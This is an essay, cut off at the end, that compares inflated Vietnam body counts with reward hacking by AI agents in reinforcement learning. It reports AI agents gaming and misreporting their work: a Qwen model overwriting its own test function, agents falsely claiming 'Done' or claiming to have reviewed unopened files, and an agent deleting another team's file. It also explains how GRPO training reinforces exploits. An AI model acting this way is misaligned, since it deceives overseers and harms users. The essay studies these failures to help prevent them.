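# The McNamara fallacy as a precedent for reward hacking by AI agents trained on task success

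## What the McNamara fallacy is and what training on task success means

The McNamara fallacy is the error of basing decisions on what is easy to measure and treating whatever isn't measured as unimportant or nonexistent. It is named after Robert S. McNamara (1916–2009), US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968. During those years, the American force in Vietnam grew from a few hundred advisers to 485,000 troops. McNamara had analysed the efficiency of American bombers during the Second World War, then risen through financial planning at the Ford Motor Company. He had been Ford's president for less than five weeks when he accepted President Kennedy's offer, according to the Wilson Center's *McNamara, Robert S*.

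The best-known episode of McNamara's tenure concerns the body count, the number of enemy dead that US and allied units in Vietnam reported after an action. The military used it to measure progress, and it was inflated by officers whose careers depended on it. AI developers now face a problem that looks similar. They train AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. The training rewards task success, and some agents obtain the reward without doing the task.

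### Yankelovich's four steps

Daniel Yankelovich, a social scientist who had founded a marketing research firm, coined the term in a talk called "The New Odds" on 15 October 1971. The talk was about marketing, and the audience was the Sales Executives Club of New York. A trade magazine, *Sales Management*, printed a version a month later, and Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces the central passage. People who apply McNamara's discipline too literally, Yankelovich argued, go through four steps:

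1. They measure whatever is easy to measure. Yankelovich had no objection to this "as far as it goes".
2. They disregard what they cannot easily measure, or give it an arbitrary number, which is "artificial and misleading".
3. They presume that what they cannot easily measure is not very important. "This is blindness."
4. They say that what they cannot easily measure does not exist. "This is suicide."

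The first two steps are things people do with data, while the last two are beliefs. An organisation can knowingly take the second step because it has no better option, without ever taking the third.

Some later accounts say Yankelovich blamed this approach for the American defeat in Vietnam, but his own example was a car survey. According to Jono's *The McNamara Fallacy*, Yankelovich had given Ford research on small cars that included both demographic figures and findings about what such cars meant to people. Ford kept the figures, which mattered less, and discarded the findings about meaning. Yankelovich also stressed that he meant no disrespect to McNamara, whom he called brilliant and dedicated.

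McNamara does not seem to have held the fourth step. In a memoir passage quoted in The Friday Times' *Lessons Of Vietnam* (2022), he called quantification a language for adding precision to reasoning, and added that "it cannot deal with issues of morality, beauty and love". He wrote that long after the war, so it is weak evidence of how he read the figures at the time. His conduct in office is better evidence. Texas Tech University's *Archive Resources on Robert S. McNamara* credits him with replacing territory with body counts as the measure of success, but dates his first doubts about the war to 1965. By November 1967 he was recommending a freeze on troop levels and an end to the bombing of North Vietnam.

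### Three failures in one story

Popular retellings group several failures under the McNamara fallacy. In an essay for the magazine UnHerd, Pimentel (2025) describes three different failures, committed by different people, within a few sentences: statistics failed to capture loyalties, villages were bombed to produce good figures, and commanders inflated body counts.

A person who reads the numbers commits the McNamara fallacy by leaving out what nobody can count. By one account, Brigadier General Edward Lansdale told McNamara in early 1962 that his list of measures should include the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese, and McNamara erased the entry for them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) points out that automatic checkers in AI training commonly reward a correct final answer regardless of the steps that led to it.

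Changing behaviour to raise the count falls under Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once someone rewards people or systems for raising it. The number may be accurate, but it no longer tracks the goal. Pimentel's essay gives bombed villages as the Vietnam example but cites no source for them. An AI agent does something similar when it meets a faulty test and writes code that returns the wrong value the test expects. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) examines this behaviour.

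Falsifying the count is different again, because the reported number or statement is untrue. Commanders in Vietnam reported more enemy dead than there were. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that reported "Done" without updating the pull request its user had asked for (a set of proposed code changes awaiting review).

The three can occur separately. An honest body count would still have left out the enemy's morale and political support, so better auditing would have fixed the falsification but not the fallacy. The fallacy can also occur without any reward, whereas Goodhart's law requires one. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, distinguishes using measurement for diagnosis from using it to reward and punish. A police department uses crime reports for diagnosis when it consults them to decide where to send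 squad cars. Once managers use the same reports to reward and punish, gaming follows.

Goodhart's law itself covers several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant, whose classification *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises, distinguish four:

- regressional: choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors in the measurement;
- extremal: a relation between measure and goal that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes;
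- causal: someone raises the measure by a route that has no effect on the goal;
- adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the measure.

Only the adversarial variant requires someone to look for the gap between measure and goal, so a score can diverge from its goal without anyone having gamed it.

The fallacy and Goodhart's law often work in sequence. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, discusses a small model of how this happens. Suppose only two things matter, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and the true value of a situation is *x* + *y*. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Someone who can measure happiness but not beauty pushes *x* as high as it will go and ends at *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, with a true value of about 4.25. That is worse than a starting point of *x* = *y* = 3, which has a true value of 6, but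 slightly better than one of *x* = *y* = 2, which has a true value of 4.

Neth uses Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general result that when features compete for the same resources, maximising a measure that omits some of them eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. The damage depends on how low that value is and on the starting conditions. Nobody in the example cheats or lies, because an incomplete measure and steady pressure to maximise it are enough to produce this result.

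### How training on task success works

Reinforcement learning creates this kind of pressure. It trains a model by having it attempt tasks and scoring the attempts. In a simplified coding example, the model receives a description of a bug and a copy of the software, then reads files, edits them, runs commands and stops. A program tests the edited software and assigns the attempt a numerical reward, such as 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails. The training procedure then updates the model, slightly changing its numerical settings so that actions in high-reward attempts become more likely on similar tasks and actions in low-reward attempts become less likely. This cycle repeats over a great many attempts.

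In training, reward is a score used to update the model, not a payment the model receives. The update changes the model's behaviour whether or not it expected a reward or has any concept of one. A model is reward-seeking if it chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded, and a high score alone is not enough to show this.

The update also depends entirely on the number. If an attempt earned a 1 by a trick, the trick becomes more likely next time. The result is reward hacking, which means obtaining a high reward without achieving what the designer wanted. The problem is older than today's language models. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a trained system that put collecting reward above other measures of success. The problem has become more pressing because developers increasingly use reinforcement learning for complex work such as software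 development. The US standards institute NIST notes that they have begun to encounter reward hacking in this work.

*Steering RL Training* describes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming puzzles and rewarded correct solutions. They deliberately left one loophole that let the model overwrite the function that tested its answers. No prompt or example pointed the model to the loophole. Within about 80 to 100 training steps, the model was exploiting it in every run the researchers observed, and after training it did so 79% of the time in the evaluation environment. The experiment shows that a model can quickly learn to exploit an available loophole, but it doesn't measure how common loopholes are in commercial training, since the researchers planted this one.

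Definitions of reward hacking vary in strictness. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, counts any case in which a model satisfies a task's checks while violating its intent. Wang and colleagues write the gap between the two as

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

where *x* is the task, *y* the model's output, r* what the developers actually want and r̃ the reward they are able to compute. Reward hacking, on their account, is what happens when training shifts a model towards outputs that score high on r̃ while r* gets worse. A model whose score climbs while its real performance stays flat would count as reward hacking for Efroni and not under this stricter reading. Tests of AI agents mostly follow the broader sense.

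Those tests need a way to tell a hack from an honest success, since both produce the same score. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* uses programming problems in which one visible test contains a wrong value. Every correct solution fails that test, so passing every test is evidence of cheating. The instructions forbid tampering and tell the AI agent to stop and explain if it cannot complete the task as specified.

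AI models differ widely in how often they hack rewards. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when the safety firm Gray Swan ran current models through 25 scenarios, five times for each variant, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an AI agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The deletion improved the agent's result on the measure it was given, but that measure did not account for the other team's need for the file.

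### Reported, checked and self-generated success

A reward has to come from some judgement that the task succeeded, and there are three places to get one.

Reported success is success as claimed by whoever did the task. The body count was largely reported success, because the units that had fought supplied the number. An AI agent's closing message to its user is another example. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tara Research Team, 2026) compared such messages with records of what the agents had done, and found agents claiming to have reviewed files they had never opened. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that had read everything.

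Checked success means that a test, program or judge separate from whoever did the task has determined that it succeeded. Wang and colleagues write that the checker in training is usually a scoring model that imitates human raters' preferences, a separate AI judge, or a program such as a test suite or mathematics checker.

A self-generated reward comes from the judgement, answers or confidence of the model being trained. For instance, a developer might have a model answer a question many times and reward whichever answer it gives most often, without checking that answer against any outside fact.

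Even when a separate judge checks an AI agent's work, the verdict can repeat much of what the agent reported. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined false success reports, which are statements that a task is done when it is not, and tested whether AI judges could spot them. In one set of tasks, the agents confidently claimed completion whether or not their actions had worked, and the judges took the claim as evidence. In another set, without closing messages, the judges treated long and complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success. The best judge scored 0.54 on that second set, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Qwen model went further and overwrote its own test function, so the model itself had written the verdict that was passed on as a checked success.

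### The same outcome from different causes

Inflated body counts and false reports from AI agents are similar outcomes, but that does not establish that they share a cause. The AI agent that reported "Done" without updating the pull request had passed 225 tests but pushed its changes to the wrong place. The record does not rule out a plain mistake, which would have little in common with an officer padding a figure to get promoted. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* also found that false reports were more frequent on easier tasks, where AI agents claimed completion after barely looking.

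Anyone using Vietnam as a precedent therefore has to decide whether the cause of each of the three failures there is also present in training.

The McNamara fallacy arose from officials' choice of what to count. Developers make a comparable choice whenever they write a reward, so Yankelovich's second step is easy to find in training. The third and fourth steps are harder to find. NIST describes developers working to detect and prevent reward hacking, and they would have little reason to do so if they thought the unmeasured part of a task was unimportant.

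Under Goodhart's law, the number became unreliable because officers' careers depended on it. For an AI agent, training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Whether this can play the same role as a career incentive is debatable, because an officer could foresee a promotion, while a model need not foresee anything for training to change its behaviour.

Falsification is the least certain of the three. Officers gained from a false count because their superiors read it and acted on it. An AI agent gains from a false closing message in training only if the message affects the reward. If tests alone set the reward, a false "Done" does not increase it, so something else must cause the false message. One possible cause is training on human preferences. According to Wang and colleagues, models trained this way learn to exploit features that reliably won the raters' approval, such as an authoritative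 tone.

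## Establish how the body count worked and how far it was wrong

The body count mattered because the American plan for winning the war depended on killing enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. The US military never had permission to launch large ground invasions of Laos or North Vietnam. According to the historian Moïse in *The War in Numbers*, commanders therefore put much of their hope in wearing down the communist forces inside South Vietnam. These forces were the North Vietnamese army and the southern National Liberation Front, whose fighters Americans called the Viet Cong.

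At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave General William Westmoreland his goals for the year. Westmoreland led the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the headquarters for American forces in the country. One goal was to inflict losses at least as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. Others concerned the share of the population living in secure areas. According to *No Sure Victory* (Daddis 2009), Westmoreland pursued the goals in sequence, starting with the destruction of enemy units.

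The crossover point was the planners' term for the moment when the enemy would start consistently losing soldiers faster than it gained them. To know how close they were to it, they needed a figure for enemy losses, and the body count was their main source.

### From the battlefield to headquarters

The troops who had fought supplied the first number. H. Norman Schwarzkopf, who led a battalion in Vietnam and later commanded US forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, said that after a battle, people might radio him to ask for his body count. If he said he didn't know it, they would tell him to make one up because they had to report something. Eventually he would say 250 so that they would stop asking.

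Schwarzkopf gave this account in 1991, more than twenty years after the events. The same month he told Life magazine that he had been "forced to participate in that lie", as Deseret News' *Schwarzkopf Says Body Counts Used in Vietnam Were a Big Lie* reports. His account is one man's memory and names no particular battle, but he was admitting to false reports of his own. It differs from the usual story of an ambitious officer padding a figure. In his account, a battalion commander who had no number made one up to end a radio conversation with someone who wanted an entry for a form.

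The battalion sent its figure to a brigade, which passed it to a division, which passed it to a field force that controlled several divisions. A former captain in the 25th Infantry Division, whose testimony appears in the online library of Displaced Films, worked at the division level from April 1969. He took in the brigades' reports, posted them on maps, briefed the commanders once a day and passed the figures up to II Field Force. His description of the job did not include visiting battlefields. He said he personally knew of many cases in which the count was inflated.

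At the top of the reporting chain, MACV added an allowance for enemy wounded. For every 100 known dead, it assumed that another 28 had left the battlefield with wounds that would later kill or permanently disable them. By 1967 it was adding 35, which raised the estimated loss from the same 100 bodies by about 5%, from 128 to 135.

MACV applied the allowance to invented bodies as well as real ones. At the later rate, Schwarzkopf's 250 would have become about 338 permanent enemy losses. MACV presented its loss figures as based mainly on actual counts, but readers could not have told which losses had been counted, assumed or made up.

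### Short tours and the cost of a low figure

MACV pressed unit commanders for high body counts, and Moïse writes that an officer who failed to produce them damaged his chances of promotion. Some officers counted civilians caught in the crossfire as enemy troops, and others made up the figures.

Short command tours made the pressure worse. Army officers generally held a field command for only six or twelve months, and building roads and schools or winning support for the South Vietnamese government took much longer. Askonas (2017) argues in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* that the body count was the one number a commander could reliably raise before he left. He could do so by sending his troops after the enemy more often, at the expense of slower political work, or by counting the same dead twice, and his successor would have to deal with the consequences.

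The Army examined this problem during the war. In April 1970 its chief of staff ordered an inquiry into the professional standards of officers, and the US Army War College completed its *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970) ten weeks later. The study group collected 415 questionnaires and held seminars with about 250 officers at Army schools. It concluded that real and reported accomplishments differed in many areas, including the body count, the readiness of aircraft and the number of soldiers absent without leave.

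Seminar participants described how the pressure worked. Some had received quotas for enemy dead. Others had reported a figure, been told it was too low for the day, and gone back under orders to recount. One young officer had nearly fought an adviser to a South Vietnamese unit over a severed arm, because whoever got the arm got credit for the body. After the My Lai massacre became public, some units carried captured AK-47s to show beside unarmed corpses.

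In their written comments on the questionnaires, 189 of the 415 respondents mentioned distorted reports, more than mentioned any other problem. Their most common example was the efficiency report, the form on which a superior rated an officer. Respondents also cited body counts, absence figures and reports on the security of the countryside, so 189 is not the number of officers who complained about the body count.

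The US Army War College study has other weaknesses. Its sample was heavy with promising officers at the Army's schools, and the study group said it did not statistically represent the officer corps. Most of the data were perceptions, some of them from junior officers with grievances against their seniors. The worksheet for seminar leaders also contained a ready-made statement that indicators such as the body count "tempt officers to cheat", which may have influenced what the leaders noticed. The study is still good evidence that false reporting was familiar to officers of many ranks and branches, but it is a poor guide to how much of the body count was false.

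Its account of causes is also more careful than the usual one, which blames ambition alone. The study group could not decide whether the misuse of statistics caused dishonest reports or resulted from inexperienced management. It described a cycle in which officers changed posts too quickly to learn their jobs properly, and so relied on figures to judge their subordinates. The subordinates believed that one mistake could ruin a career, and sent up only good news. Their superiors, who also changed posts quickly, lacked the time or the knowledge to challenge it.

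It is hard to tell whether officers inflated body counts out of ambition or fear. One general quoted in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* wrote that many commanders filed false reports to avoid losing their commands. Refusing to promote officers for high counts would not have removed that motive.

### Operation Speedy Express

The pressure had its most notorious results in the Mekong Delta, the densely populated rice-growing region south of Saigon. The Army's Ninth Infantry Division ran an offensive there, Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969. Major General Julian Ewell commanded the division for most of that time. The division reported 10,899 enemy dead and lost 267 Americans, a ratio of about 41 to one. It captured 748 weapons.

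The last figure is hard to reconcile with the first, because the guerrillas in the area were known to be well armed, yet roughly one weapon was captured for every 15 reported dead. Colonel David Hackworth, who led one of the division's battalions, wrote in a memoir that the Ninth captured fewer weapons per enemy killed than any other division in Vietnam.

Troops offered an innocent explanation for the missing weapons, reporting that bullets had destroyed them or that the dead had dropped them in canals and flooded fields. A soldier who took part in the operation rejected this in a letter to Westmoreland, by then the Army's chief of staff. He wrote that many of the canals and all of the paddies were dry for part of the year, and that Westmoreland must have known the story was made up. Major Edwin Deagle analysed the division's statistics and found that one of its ten infantry battalions had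 captured 40% of the weapons. Water and mud alone are unlikely to explain such a difference between battalions of the same division.

A letter signed only "Concerned Sergeant", which arrived in May 1970, is a central document in *A My Lai a Month* (Turse, 2008). The sergeant wrote that commanders constantly demanded a big body count and that his unit's policy was to shoot anyone who ran. He said that helicopters hovered over farmers until they panicked and ran, and then the gunners killed them, and that snipers shot people in the fields from long range. He knew of no direct order to shoot civilians, but thought the results were the same as if there had been one.

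The sergeant also estimated that a brigade of four battalions killed 1,200 to 1,500 people a month. If only a tenth of them were civilians, he reckoned, that was 120 to 150 murders, or "a My Lay each month". The division's own total comes to about 60 reported dead a day, or six for each infantry battalion, but the sergeant put the figure for a single battalion at 15 to 20 a day. Either his unit was far above the average or he guessed too high. His comparison also understated the My Lai massacre, in which American troops killed more than 500 people.

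The pattern he described is better supported than his arithmetic. Turse interviewed officers and enlisted men from the division and searched several archives. Major William Taylor recalled flying with Colonel Ira Hunt, Ewell's deputy, when the door gunner opened fire on people in a rice paddy. When Taylor asked how Hunt knew they were Viet Cong, Hunt said they wore black pajamas, which farm workers also wore. Hunt reported two enemy killed. Jeffrey Record, an adviser in another Delta province, watched gunships fire on a herd of water buffalo and the six or seven children tending it. Record wrote in 1971 that the official count included the dead boys and even the buffalo. Lieutenant General Robert Gard, who had commanded the division's artillery, said there was no question that the division's operations had killed civilians.

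Hunt denied the charge. In a 2006 interview he said the division did its best to protect civilians, and that he found it unbelievable that people would shoot them just to raise a count. He also said the division did not fire artillery near villages, but Gard remembered arguing with Ewell about doing that. Several witnesses with no common interest contradict Hunt on the pressure for a high body count, but none can say what share of the 10,899 were civilians. In a December 1969 document, the National Liberation Front claimed that 3,000 people had been killed in four months, most of them old people, women and children, but the Front was a party to the war.

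The Army's acting general counsel took the sergeant's letter seriously enough to ask a respected Vietnam veteran for an anonymous review of it. The reviewer wrote that Vietnam could make or destroy an officer's career, and that units might also earn rest periods, leave and decorations by their counts. The reviewer thought this would make the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every dead Vietnamese as an enemy, "practically irresistible". By this account, the enlisted men who did the shooting had an incentive to raise the count, as their officers did. The secretary of the Army discussed the allegations with General Creighton Abrams, the top commander in Vietnam, but no investigation followed.

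In April 1969, with Speedy Express still under way, Abrams had already moved Ewell from the division to command II Field Force, then the largest American combat command in the world. The reports that the captain from the 25th Division passed up now went to Ewell's headquarters. The move showed every officer in the Delta that a commander could advance after reporting exceptionally high figures and using methods that infuriated the American officials working on pacification (the effort to bring the countryside under government control), though the timing doesn't prove that the count won him the post.

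During Speedy Express, a body count could be misleading even when the number of dead was right. If a gunner killed a farmer and an officer reported an enemy dead, an inspector who counted corpses might have found the total correct. The report was false because it called the farmer an enemy, and demand for a high count may have led to the killing itself.

### Boats searched and hamlets rated

In 1964 American advisers to the South Vietnamese navy began judging its coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month for weapons and other contraband. The Vietnamese officer who commanded the patrols later said that crews went where fishing boats were most concentrated, because they could search many there quickly. He said they spent less time in the places where they were more likely to find the enemy.

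The officer does not suggest that the crews invented searches. The monthly total could have been accurate even as the patrols became worse at stopping smugglers. An audit of the logbooks would have found nothing wrong. To fix the measure, the advisers would have had to ask what the searches were for.

The Hamlet Evaluation System had a different problem, because the people rating conditions were also responsible for them. Introduced in 1967, it graded South Vietnamese hamlets on security and on services such as schools and health care. Grade A meant the government had practically eliminated the National Liberation Front. B and C meant reasonably secure control, D and E meant growing enemy influence, and VC meant the enemy was plainly in charge.

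Moïse identifies two biases that inflated the ratings. The more important was that Vietnamese and American officers, whose careers benefited when their areas seemed to be doing well, could influence the grades and often did. The other could arise without dishonesty. The South Vietnamese government had no administration in settlements that the enemy controlled completely and might not recognise them as hamlets, so they could be missing from the list.

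The ratings still recorded bad news. This table, calculated from the hamlet counts that Moïse gives, shows how they changed around the communists' general offensive of early 1968.

| Date | Hamlets graded | Graded A to C | Graded VC | Listed as "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 11,830 | 40% | 33% | not given |
| January 1968 | 11,846 | 45% | 32% | 916 |
| May 1968 | 11,563 | 40% | 35% | 1,160 |
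| January 1969 | 11,347 | 60% | 25% | 1,668 |
| January 1970 | 11,340 | 81% | 5% | not given |

The share under reasonable government control fell by about five percentage points after the offensive and then rose steeply. Moïse accepts that the later gains were largely real, and considers the hamlet ratings probably more realistic than the body count. The ratings are still inexact, because nobody had probably evaluated most of the hamlets listed as "Other" in the last column. If all 1,668 "Other" hamlets in January 1969 had been insecure, the share under control would have been about 53% instead of 60%.

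Accurate grades could also make the situation look better than it was. By the start of 1970, four-fifths of the graded hamlets were in the top three grades, but fewer than 4% had an A. Under "fast-and-thin" pacification, the authorities preferred superficial control of many hamlets to firmer control of fewer. Whatever the reasons for adopting it, such a policy does well on a measure that counts hamlets above a given grade.

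### What the generals said afterwards

Schwarzkopf and the War College's officers saw the count mostly from below, but Douglas Kinnard asked the generals. Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, had been MACV's chief of operations analysis in 1966–67 and returned to Vietnam in 1969 to command artillery. In 1974, as a political scientist at the University of Vermont, he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. He promised them anonymity and later interviewed some of them.

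Frank Jones, a fellow of the Army War College, reports the survey results in an essay on Kinnard's book *The War Managers* (1977). About 111 generals replied, 64% of those asked. Of them, 61% said that the body count was "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio, which compared enemy with friendly dead, a misleading way to estimate progress. One general wrote that the scale of the false reporting was a blot on the Army's honour.

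The 61% comes to about 68 generals, or about 39% of those Kinnard approached. The views of those who did not reply are unknown. Most of the respondents thought the United States should have avoided the war, and bitterness about it may have coloured their answers. But they had received the reports and often forwarded them, so they were criticising a system they had taken part in, and anonymity made it easier to be frank.

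"Often inflated" describes only how frequently reports were too high. A general could truthfully choose it if a third of the reports were slightly too high or if most were wildly wrong, so the survey cannot show how far the national total was off.

### How far the total was wrong

Historians disagree about the size of the error less than officers' descriptions of their reports would suggest. Askonas estimates that American figures were off by no more than 15 or 20%, based on what is now known about communist casualties. He argues that small infantry patrols inflated their counts the most, but that the largest share of the total came from artillery and bombing, where he considers the assessments more controlled and conservative.

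Moïse also thinks the overall figure was not seriously exaggerated, but for a different reason. He accepts that officers exaggerated wildly, but says that fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died did so where American or allied troops could count them. Many died under bombs and shells in places nobody inspected, others died of disease, and their comrades carried some of the bodies away. He thinks these uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the false ones, and may have outnumbered them.

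A body count could have the right total even if many of the reported deaths were false. Suppose that 1,000 enemy soldiers die in a month and allied troops find 450 of the bodies. Their units report 1,000 dead, but 550 of those are civilians, duplicates or inventions. The total is right because the 550 false deaths offset the 550 that the troops missed. Almost every general in Kinnard's survey could have called such a count inflated, and a historian comparing totals would still have found it accurate.

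The two explanations do not fit together well. Askonas relies on careful assessment of deaths from artillery and bombing, but Moïse writes that troops could seldom inspect the target areas afterwards. If Moïse is right, much of that assessment must have been estimation, and the totals agreed more by luck than by method. There is also little to check the totals against, since Moïse notes that the communist side published few detailed statistics during or after the war. The range of 15 or 20% is therefore best read as one historian's estimate.

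An error of that size, even if real, would not by itself be evidence of cheating. Late in 1967 MACV discovered that it had been undercounting South Vietnamese military deaths, because South Vietnamese reports left out men who reached medical care and then died. Correcting this raised the 1966 figure from 9,469 to 11,953, so the original had been about 21% too low. The mistake came from how the reports defined these deaths, and the low figure harmed South Vietnam by encouraging American complaints that its army was not doing its share.

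The body count was least reliable for judging individual battalion commanders, whose careers the Army used it to decide. In a national total for a year, invented deaths and uncounted deaths could offset each other. But when one commander invented 250 deaths, another's failure to count the dead beneath a bombed forest did not make the first commander's figure more accurate.

### More than a hundred indicators

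MACV measured much more than the body count, including security in the countryside and the training of South Vietnamese forces. Daddis, an Army officer when he wrote, calls the familiar story that headquarters focused only on the body count an "inaccurate simplification". A MACV directive held by DocsTeach, an online collection of historical documents, lists 110 measures for the campaign against the insurgency, and Askonas counts more than 180 in all. According to *Judging What's Vital*, a 2011 History News Network essay, the hamlet system alone generated about 90,000 pages a month, and the Army in Vietnam produced 14,000 pounds of reports a day.

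All these figures did not give MACV a clear view of the war. Its staff put more work into collecting them than into analysing them, and there were so many that a commentator could find some to support almost any opinion of the war. Americans who knew little of Vietnamese language or society found it easier to count incidents and weapons than to judge a movement's political strength. Many officers understood that morale and will mattered and could not be measured, but under pressure to show progress they used what they could count.

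This revision refutes the claim that MACV had only one indicator. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the body count dominated the lives of combat units, because Westmoreland could have been reading dozens of reports in Saigon while a battalion commander in the Delta worried about the one figure his superiors asked for. Taylor, who served under Ewell, recalled that in the Ninth Division the "body count was everything". The captain in the 25th Division had the same impression of the war as a whole.

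Daddis's evidence also shows that headquarters tried to measure loyalty and security rather than simply declaring them unimportant. It stopped at the second step in Yankelovich's account of the McNamara fallacy, and its numbers made both seem better understood than they were.

The strategy was a more serious problem than the counting errors, because even a flawless body count would have measured progress on a plan that could not work. Commanders pursued the crossover point on the assumption that enough losses would break the enemy's ability or will to continue. In Askonas's account, they were not far wrong about *L*, but they badly underestimated the casualties the enemy would accept and how far it could control its own losses by declining to fight. If the enemy could lower *L* whenever *R* fell behind, no number of successful battles would bring the crossover closer for long. MACV's figures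 for total enemy strength also had serious faults, which caused a separate dispute with the CIA.

In December 1965, two months before the Honolulu conference, President Johnson asked McNamara whether victory was uncertain whatever the military did. McNamara agreed that it was and said they had been too optimistic. The timing casts doubt on the popular account that inflated body counts deceived him into believing the United States was winning the war.

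A comparison with AI agents can safely rest on the finding that officers whose careers depended on the body count, and who reported it themselves, often falsified it or changed what their troops did to raise it. The evidence is testimony from officers ranging from lieutenants to generals, the Army's own inquiry and the record of Operation Speedy Express. The size of the error in the overall total is still disputed and may have been modest. The defeat had other causes, mainly a mistaken idea of what enemy deaths would achieve. Vietnam can therefore support a warning that rewarding self-reported results corrupts the reports, but it is much weaker support for the prediction that an organisation will fail because its totals are wrong.

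## Find out what the AI agent was rewarded for

A separate check usually scores an AI agent's work in training, whereas a battalion commander in Vietnam supplied his own score. This makes the agent's score harder to invent, but the check may still accept work that the developer didn't want.

### One step of training

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common training method. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes it as sampling several attempts from the same starting point, scoring them, and updating the model according to how each attempt did relative to the group. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. The update makes behaviour with a positive advantage more likely and behaviour with a negative advantage less likely.

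Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task. One solves it, two pass by exploiting a weakness in the tests, and five fail. Each pass earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0, so the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Subtracting that average from each reward gives all three passes, including the two exploits, an advantage of +0.625, and each failure an advantage of −0.375.

A simplified version of the update multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by the exponential of its advantage, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The multiplier is about 1.87 for a pass and 0.69 for a failure. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a check that catches both exploits and scores them 0.

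| Kind of attempt | Share before | Share after, if the check misses exploits | Share after, if it catches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 12.5% | 21% | 28% |
| Exploit | 25% | 41% | 21% |
| Failure | 62.5% | 38% | 51% |

If the check misses the exploits, there are still two of them for every honest solution after the update, because both kinds of pass got the same reward and therefore the same advantage and multiplier. Further steps under this rule would keep that ratio while the failures gradually disappeared, leaving a model that solves the task a third of the time and cheats the other two-thirds. Every attempt would then pass and every reward would equal the average, so the updates would stop changing the model.

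GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which here gives about +1.29 for a pass and −0.77 for a failure. This makes the step larger, but the exploit and the honest solution still receive the same advantage.

A developer watching the pass rate would see it rise from 37.5% to 62%. Part of that gain would be real, because honest solutions also became more common. So this step would not count as reward hacking under the stricter definition, which requires real performance to get worse.

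When the check catches the exploits, the average reward falls to 0.125. The honest solution's advantage rises to +0.875, and everything else gets −0.125. After one step, the model solves the task more often than it cheats. If the check caught only one of two kinds of exploit, the other kind would still have the same advantage as the honest solution, so training would favour the exploits that the check could not detect.

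### How exploits take over

The simple rule flatters the honest solution by holding the ratio steady. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a more realistic update. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common name for training on checked success. In their simplest case, a model chooses among a correct answer with probability *c*, an exploit with probability *h* and a wrong answer that the check rejects. The balance between exploits and correct answers changes at the rate

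d/dt ln(h/c) = (1 − c − h)(h − c)

When exploits are more common than correct answers, the right-hand side is positive and exploits become even more common relative to them. With the shares from the worked example, the right-hand side is 0.625 × 0.125, or about 0.08. The update adds up a contribution from every successful attempt, so two exploits contribute twice and one correct answer once. If correct answers were more common, the same formula would favour them.

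Larger networks are less predictable because the same settings produce both correct answers and exploits, so strengthening one can strengthen or weaken the other. In Moya and colleagues' small simulations, the starting mix made a large difference. When exploits were 10% of accepted answers at the start, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout the recorded training.

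They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, but checked only the last two digits of its answers. Each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits. After training, 99.4% of the model's answers to the test prompts passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had planted the hint and shown the model examples of the exploit beforehand, so the result shows how large the gap between reward and correctness can be, but not how often such gaps occur.

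A model's initial rate of cheating does not reliably predict how soon cheating will become frequent. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs of two small models on programming problems. A solution earned the same 3 points whether it passed the full tests or only a weaker check that a loophole exposed. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the point where at least half of their attempts were exploits, and repeated runs of the same training reached it at different times.

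Sampling more attempts per problem could bring that moment forward, because training can't reinforce an exploit until the model has tried it. If a model exploits the check once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing an exploit, and a group of 64 has about a 47% chance.

It cannot reinforce good behaviour that the model hasn't tried, either. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters on simple grid games. One was a boat race that gave points for crossing arrows in the right direction, though the designers wanted completed laps. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. For the two largest, the visible reward settled at about 22, while the hidden score for real progress ended near 0 out of a possible 50 or so. The attempts contained no complete laps.

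Before training, the same models performed badly on both measures and showed no such gap between them, so training produced the gap. The prompts never mentioned laps, so the models weren't disobeying an instruction when they found an unintended way to score.

### Experiments that change the check

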